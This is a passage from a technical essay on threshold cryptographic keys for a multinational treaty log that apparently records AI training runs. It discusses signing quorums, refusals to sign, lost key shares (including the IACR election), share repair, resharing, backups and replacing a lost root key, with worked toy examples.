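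A threat to stop signing works best when the halt would hurt the other states more than the one making the threat. The United States and China have large intelligence services and could learn something about each other's data centres without the log. Brazil would probably have fewer alternatives. The two rivals could therefore go without the log for longer, and a quorum rule that required both of them would let either one halt signing alone.

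Under a 4-of-5 rule, the log can do without any one state's signature, but once a state leaves, it needs all four of the others. The log could do without Brazil's signature on 2 March, but has needed it since the American refusal on 3 March. Brazil could therefore ask for a concession even if it had no part in the dispute. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two states would have to leave before any of the others gained this power. Checkpoints with fewer signatures than the quorum also reduce this power, because a refusal then takes less away from everyone else.

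### Refusal as a treaty event

The dispute over New START became partly a legal argument about whether Russia could suspend the treaty. The United States said the suspension was invalid and Russia still owed it data, but Russia sent none. A log treaty could avoid some of this argument by stating what happens after seven days without a signature. The parties would have to meet within a fixed time, the remaining states could publish with fewer signatures than the quorum requires, and inspectors could examine any training runs logged during the gap.

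If the treaty also imposed automatic penalties, a state could cut a rival's cable and have the rival penalised for the outage. The event should therefore record the absence without assigning blame, and its automatic consequences should replace the lost information, not punish. The parties could decide separately whether the state had broken the treaty. Its refusal to deliver even one signature through an embassy would be good evidence that it had.

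The duty to sign could also go into a separate technical agreement. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement with the United States. Those announcements gave the United States much less information than New START had, but the case shows that a narrow agreement can stay in force when a government suspends a broader one.

The other states should not retaliate by withholding their own signatures. With the United States and Japan absent, signing can resume once either one returns. If China switched off its node in response, two of the three absent states would have to return.

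## When key shares are lost

A state that wants to sign may be unable to because its key share no longer exists. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, had to abandon an election because one official had lost a key.

### The cryptographers' election

IACR's members voted online from 17 October to 16 November 2025 for three directors and four officers. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots. Three trustees had each created a key pair, and the association required all three private keys to decrypt the result so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes.

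Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that when voting closed, two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption but the third could not. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) names the third trustee as Moti Yung. The IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Yung resigned as trustee, and the IACR scheduled a new vote with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December.

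For the new vote, IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and wrote clearer procedures for handling keys. heise online's *WTF* calls the new rule a slight weakening of security, which is fair, since two trustees can now read votes without the third. But if each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, an election that needs all three keys fails 14.3% of the time, while one that needs only two fails 0.7%. Benaloh and colleagues had warned in 2024 that requiring every trustee is even more fragile than relying on a single key.

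IACR lost its data because the key was for decryption. Losing a signing key does less damage. Anyone can still verify the old checkpoints with the public key alone, and the entries those checkpoints cover remain readable. The states can't sign new checkpoints with the lost key, but they can create a replacement. So they can set a stricter threshold for signing than for decryption. If the log also contained encrypted entries, such as confidential details of training runs, the key to those entries would need a lower threshold or more backups.

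### How long a quorum lasts

Suppose seven states hold a 5-of-7 key, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing its share, independently of the others. If nobody replaces lost shares, each share survives ten years with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. The chance that exactly five shares survive is 26.0%, exactly six 12.9%, and all seven 2.8%. The states therefore have about a 42% chance of still having a quorum after ten years.

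If they restore every lost share at the end of each year, they lose the key only when at least three shares disappear in the same year. The chance of losing none is 69.8%, of losing one 25.7% and of losing two 4.1%, so the key survives each year with probability 99.62%. It survives ten years with probability 0.9962¹⁰, or about 96%.

| Rule | Quorum left after ten years, no repairs | With yearly repairs | With monthly repairs |
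|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 68% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 33% | 80% | 98% |
| 5-of-5 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 5-of-7 | 42% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

(Repairs don't help under 5-of-5, for a reason explained below.)

The 5% figure is only an assumption, and a careful government should do better. The assumption that losses are independent is more worrying. If several states used the same model of HSM, one faulty update could erase all their shares on the same day, too quickly for any repair schedule to help.

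### Finding a loss in time

The states can repair a share only if they know it is missing. Each state's share of the standing key is in regular use, so a loss will soon be noticed. A share of the root key stays in a safe between ceremonies, and if the other four states always sign without it, the loss may go unnoticed for years.

A failed proof of possession reveals a lost share. The other states send a fresh random number, and the holder signs it with an ordinary Schnorr signature, using its share as the private key. They check the signature against the holder's public share value from the key generation transcript. In the toy example, state 2 has the share 76 and the public share value 64⁷⁶ mod 607 = 388. It picks a nonce of 30 and sends the commitment 64³⁰ mod 607 = 601. For a challenge of 7, it answers (30 + 7 × 76) mod 101 = 57. The others confirm that 64⁵⁷ and 601 × 388⁷ both equal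 212 modulo 607.

The number has to be new each time, or a state could give the same answer every year. The root hash of that morning's checkpoint would work, because nobody could have known it in advance.

IANA asks its recovery share holders for proof of possession every year. The table suggests that states with a 4-of-5 key should ask monthly. A fixed schedule also helps because a ministry that has lost its share may be too embarrassed to report it.

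The proof shows that a state can use its share, but not that it can sign with the others. Its software might be out of date, or the only official who knew how to run it might have retired. The states should therefore make trial signatures too. Under either 4-of-5 or 5-of-7, two sessions with well-chosen groups are enough to include every state. Neither test can detect a stolen copy of a share.

### Repairing one share

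Suppose state 2 has lost its share of the 2-of-3 key. States 1 and 3, with shares 59 and 93, could calculate the missing 76 if they pooled their shares, but they would then have the whole key. *A survey and refinement of repairable threshold schemes* (Laing and Stinson, 2018) describes a way to restore the share without revealing anyone else's.

The height of a straight line at 2 is halfway between its heights at 1 and 3, so each helper's weight is one half. Modulo 101, 51 acts as one half, because twice 51 is 102, which equals 1. State 1 computes 51 × 59, which is 80 modulo 101, and state 3 computes 51 × 93, which is 97. The sum is 177, or 76 modulo 101, which is state 2's share. If the helpers sent 80 and 97 directly to state 2, it could double them and learn both helpers' shares, so they mix the numbers first.

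1. State 1 splits 80 into two random parts, 33 and 47. It keeps 33 and sends 47 to state 3.
2. State 3 splits 97 into 12 and 85. It sends 12 to state 1 and keeps 85.
3. State 1 adds 33 and 12 and sends 45 to state 2. State 3 adds 47 and 85, which leaves 31, and sends that.
4. State 2 adds 45 and 31 and has its share of 76 again.

State 2 sees only two random-looking numbers that add up to its own share. In general, the missing share of holder r is

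sᵣ = the sum of ζᵢ × sᵢ over t helpers i,

where the weight ζᵢ is the product of (r − j)/(i − j) over the other helpers j. Each helper splits its term ζᵢ × sᵢ into t random parts, one for each helper including itself. It then adds up the parts it has and sends the total to holder r.

With four helpers, this takes 16 messages. Laing and Stinson cut the number to ten by having only one helper in each pair send a part to the other, and prove that this kind of protocol can't work with fewer. Saving six messages hardly matters for five states. frost-core's *Repairable Threshold Scheme*, part of a software library for FROST, uses the longer version.

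Repair takes at least t helpers. If t − 1 holders could reconstruct another holder's share, they would have t shares and could sign without anyone else. Under 4-of-5, a state that loses its share therefore needs help from all four other states, and any of them could refuse or ask for something in return. Under 5-of-5, repair is impossible because only four helpers remain.

Laing and Stinson assume that the helpers follow the protocol. If state 3 sent 32 instead of 31, state 2 would get 77. State 2 would notice, because 64⁷⁷ leaves 552 instead of its public share value, 388, but it wouldn't know which helper was at fault. The helpers could fix this by publishing commitments to all the parts, as they do in key generation.

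Some arrangements make repair easier. In the Mithril scheme for a 4-of-5 key, each pair of states has a secret in common, so if one state loses its share, each of the other four sends it a copy of the secret they had in common. If the states use separate signatures, a state that loses its key creates another, and the other four sign a new list of public keys.

A repaired share is identical to the original, so if the original was stolen, the thief can still use it. A state that doesn't know what happened to its share should ask for resharing instead.

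### New shares for the same key

In resharing, at least t holders each split their own share, as a secret, among the new holders. Suppose states 1 and 3 want to create a new set of 2-of-3 shares. State 1 picks a random line that starts at its share, 59 + 20x, and state 3 picks 93 + 6x. Each new holder combines the two values it receives using the weights 52 and 50, the same weights that recover the key from shares 59 and 93.

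| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 (59 + 20x) | 79 | 99 | 18 |
| From state 3 (93 + 6x) | 99 | 4 | 10 |
| New share (52 × the first value + 50 × the second) | 69 | 96 | 22 |

The new shares lie on the line 42 + 27x. The slope has changed, but the line still starts at 42 because 52 × 59 + 50 × 93 leaves 42. The private key is the same, so the public key is still 339 and verifiers don't have to do anything. The new holders could be the original three states or three different ones. To raise the threshold to three, states 1 and 3 would deal shares from random quadratic curves instead of lines.

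Wong, Wang and Wing, in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, found a hole in earlier versions of this method. Suppose state 3 deals from the line 94 + 6x. Its values all lie on one line and pass the Feldman check, but the new shares belong to a different key. Wong and colleagues therefore add a second test. Each dealer publishes a commitment to its share, and the new holders combine these commitments with the same weights. With honest dealers the result is

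342⁵² × 284⁵⁰ → 339,

which matches the public key. If state 3 started from 94, the result would be 270.

In their storage system, the new holders can't always tell which dealer lied, and might have to retry with different groups, up to nine times for a 3-of-5 key. The parties to a treaty log would identify the liar immediately, because the transcript lists state 3's public share value as 284, whereas a commitment to 94 would be 573.

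The protocol requires every new holder to confirm its share, so one state can block a resharing by objecting. The old shares should remain in use until every new holder has confirmed.

If the holders and the threshold stay the same, the states can refresh their shares more simply by dealing shares of zero. Each state picks a random line that starts at 0, and everyone adds the values they receive to their old share. If the lines add up to 10x, the shares 59, 76 and 93 again become 69, 96 and 22. In *Key Refresh*, the dealers also reveal evidence that their polynomials start at zero.

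Refreshing the shares protects against an attacker who breaks into one state's computer this year and another's next year. Wong and colleagues credit the idea of such an attacker to Ostrovsky and Yung. Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the key. In the example, share 59 from the old set and share 22 from the new one give 27 instead of the key, 42. Wong and colleagues prove that an attacker with t − 1 shares from each set can't determine the key. For a 4-of-5 key, three old shares and three new ones give six equations in seven unknowns.

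### Old shares don't expire

Resharing doesn't disable the old shares. Shares 59 and 93 still give 42, so any t former holders who kept theirs can sign.

drand recommends frequent resharing and describes a stolen share as invalid afterwards. That is true in the sense that the current members will reject a partial signature made with it. But a thief with t old shares doesn't need the current members, and outside verifiers will accept the result because the public key hasn't changed.

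After each resharing, at least n − t + 1 of the former holders must therefore destroy their old shares, including every backup. If the states used ChillDKG, this is not enough, because a state can rebuild its original share from its identity key and the session transcript. Copies of the transcript are in several capitals, so the state must tell the others about a replacement identity key and then destroy the old one, which decrypts the transcript.

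When a member leaves, the states can avoid much of this problem for the standing key by generating a new key and certifying it with the root key, instead of resharing the old one. Verifiers then reject new checkpoints from the old key as soon as its certificate expires. Resharing makes more sense for the root key, because verifiers have already installed its public key. But if the states don't trust one another to destroy their old shares, they should create a new root key, even though distributing it takes work.

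They may also want more experience with share repair and refreshing before they rely on them. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* advises developers to treat both as experimental for FROST until experts have fully reviewed their security.

### What backups add

A backup in another city makes losing a share much less likely. If the original and the backup each have an independent 5% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. With a 5-of-7 threshold and yearly repairs, the chance of losing the quorum within ten years falls from about 4% to about five in a million. The true figure would be higher, because a careless ministry could lose both copies or forget the password that protects them.

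Backups also make shares easier to steal. If each location has the same small chance of a break-in, a second copy roughly doubles the chance that a thief gets any one state's share. Stealing a 5-of-7 key takes five shares, so the chance of the whole key being stolen rises by a factor of about 2⁵, or 32. If the original risk was one in a billion, the backup is still worthwhile, but the factor grows quickly with further copies. Refreshing the shares reduces this risk too, provided that the states replace every backup at the same time.

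Benaloh and colleagues point out that when a volunteer trustee loses an election key, the public is likely to blame the organiser more than the trustee. The organiser is therefore tempted to keep backup copies of all the keys. A log operator would be under the same pressure, and might offer to store the states' backups in its own vault. The treaty should forbid this, because the operator could then collect enough shares to sign alone.

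A state can safely back up its key share with the other states by dividing the backup among them. Laing and Stinson describe a scheme in which the dealer who creates the shares also splits each one and gives every holder a piece. At least t holders have to return their pieces to restore a lost share. A treaty log would have no dealer, but each state could split its own share in the same way. The states helping to restore a share wouldn't have to exchange messages with one another. Each state has to store only a few extra numbers, but it has to divide its share again after every resharing.

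Any backup should leave out the nonces, because a restored machine might reuse them. In *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys*, Garg, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) consider existing methods unsatisfactory for keys that their owners use about once a year, which is roughly how often states would use a root key.

### Replacing a key that nobody can use

If two states lose their shares of a 4-of-5 root key and have no backups, the other three can neither sign nor repair the missing shares. If they discover the loss at a routine renewal, they have about three months to create a new root key before the standing key's current certificate expires and the log stops.

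Verifiers are hard to convince that the new root key is genuine, because the old one can't sign an introduction for it. The standing key shouldn't sign it either, because then anyone who broke into four online machines could replace the root key. Each state should therefore sign the introduction with a national key that it keeps separate from its share of the root key.

Verifiers need to know these national keys beforehand, so when the log starts, the states should add an entry with all five national public keys and the rule for replacing a lost root key. Every later checkpoint covers that entry. Anyone with an old checkpoint can then confirm that the states agreed to the rule, even though the key that signed it no longer works.

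With such a record, the replacement could go as follows.

1. The states compare the checkpoints their nodes have signed and identify the latest valid one. Suppose it covers 48,000 entries.
2. They generate a new root key at a ceremony and use it to certify a new standing key.
3. They write a succession statement containing the old and new public keys, the size and root hash of the last checkpoint, and the date. At least four states sign it with their national keys.
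4. They add the statement to the log as entry 48,001 and sign a checkpoint with the new standing key. The operator publishes a consistency proof from the old checkpoint to the new one.

A verifier checks the four national signatures and the proof before installing the new key. It then rejects anything signed under the old root key for more than 48,000 entries, because someone may later find a missing share, which would make the old key usable again.

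The consistency proof stops the operator from dropping entries during the change. On drand, a new key generation starts a new chain of random numbers, which does no harm because nobody needs the old numbers to predict the new ones. A log that restarted its history would be much less useful. If the states want to start a new log anyway, they should make the old log's last checkpoint the first entry in the new log and keep the old entries available.

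Without an agreed record, the states would have to hold a public ceremony and announce the new key from all five capitals. Everyone who runs verification software would then have to decide whether to believe the announcement and, if they do, install the key by hand. The states could avoid some of this by creating a reserve root key at the start and publishing its public key. They would have to store its shares somewhere else and test them just as often.

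Replacing a lost root key should require at least as many national signatures as the normal threshold. If three governments could replace the key after declaring it lost, they could take over the log at any time, and the 4-of-5 rule would not prevent it.

### False claims of loss

A state can easily prove that it has a share but can never prove that it has lost one. It could report that a fire destroyed the HSM while keeping a copy of the share in another building. Under 4-of-5, two states that did this would force the others to create a new root key. The two could then demand a different threshold or a new member as a condition of taking part. They could also claim that the last valid checkpoint was an earlier one, to remove an awkward entry.

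States might also falsely claim that another party's share is gone. *Paralysis Proofs*, by Zhang, Daian and colleagues, studies this problem for groups that jointly hold cryptocurrency. Their system can lower the threshold when a member disappears, so the other members might block a member's network connection and report it missing. To prevent this, anyone who claims that a member is missing must post a challenge on a public blockchain, and the member keeps its place if it answers within a fixed time. The system uses a blockchain because the accusers can't easily stop the member from posting there and everyone can see whether it answered.

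A treaty could require a similar challenge before anyone replaces the root key. The states would publish a random number through several channels outside the operator's control and wait two weeks. If anyone signed the number with the old root key, the replacement would stop, and the states would have to find out whether the claim of loss was false or a thief had at least four shares. If it was a thief, they would still need a new key, but they would also have to look for forged certificates.

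The challenge wouldn't expose two states that both pretend to have lost their shares, because the other three can't produce a signature without them. The best protection is to ensure that they gain nothing by lying. A replacement should keep the same holders, threshold and history, and states that want to change any of these should have to use the normal procedure.

Lowering the threshold after a loss would also take power away from states that did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a group in which any three of four members can act. Once one member is gone, each of the other three has a veto, which a change to 2-of-3 would remove. Their security definition therefore rules out the change. By the same reasoning, if a group had a 4-of-5 rule and one state permanently lost its share, the other four should keep the threshold at four until they had repaired the share or found a new holder.
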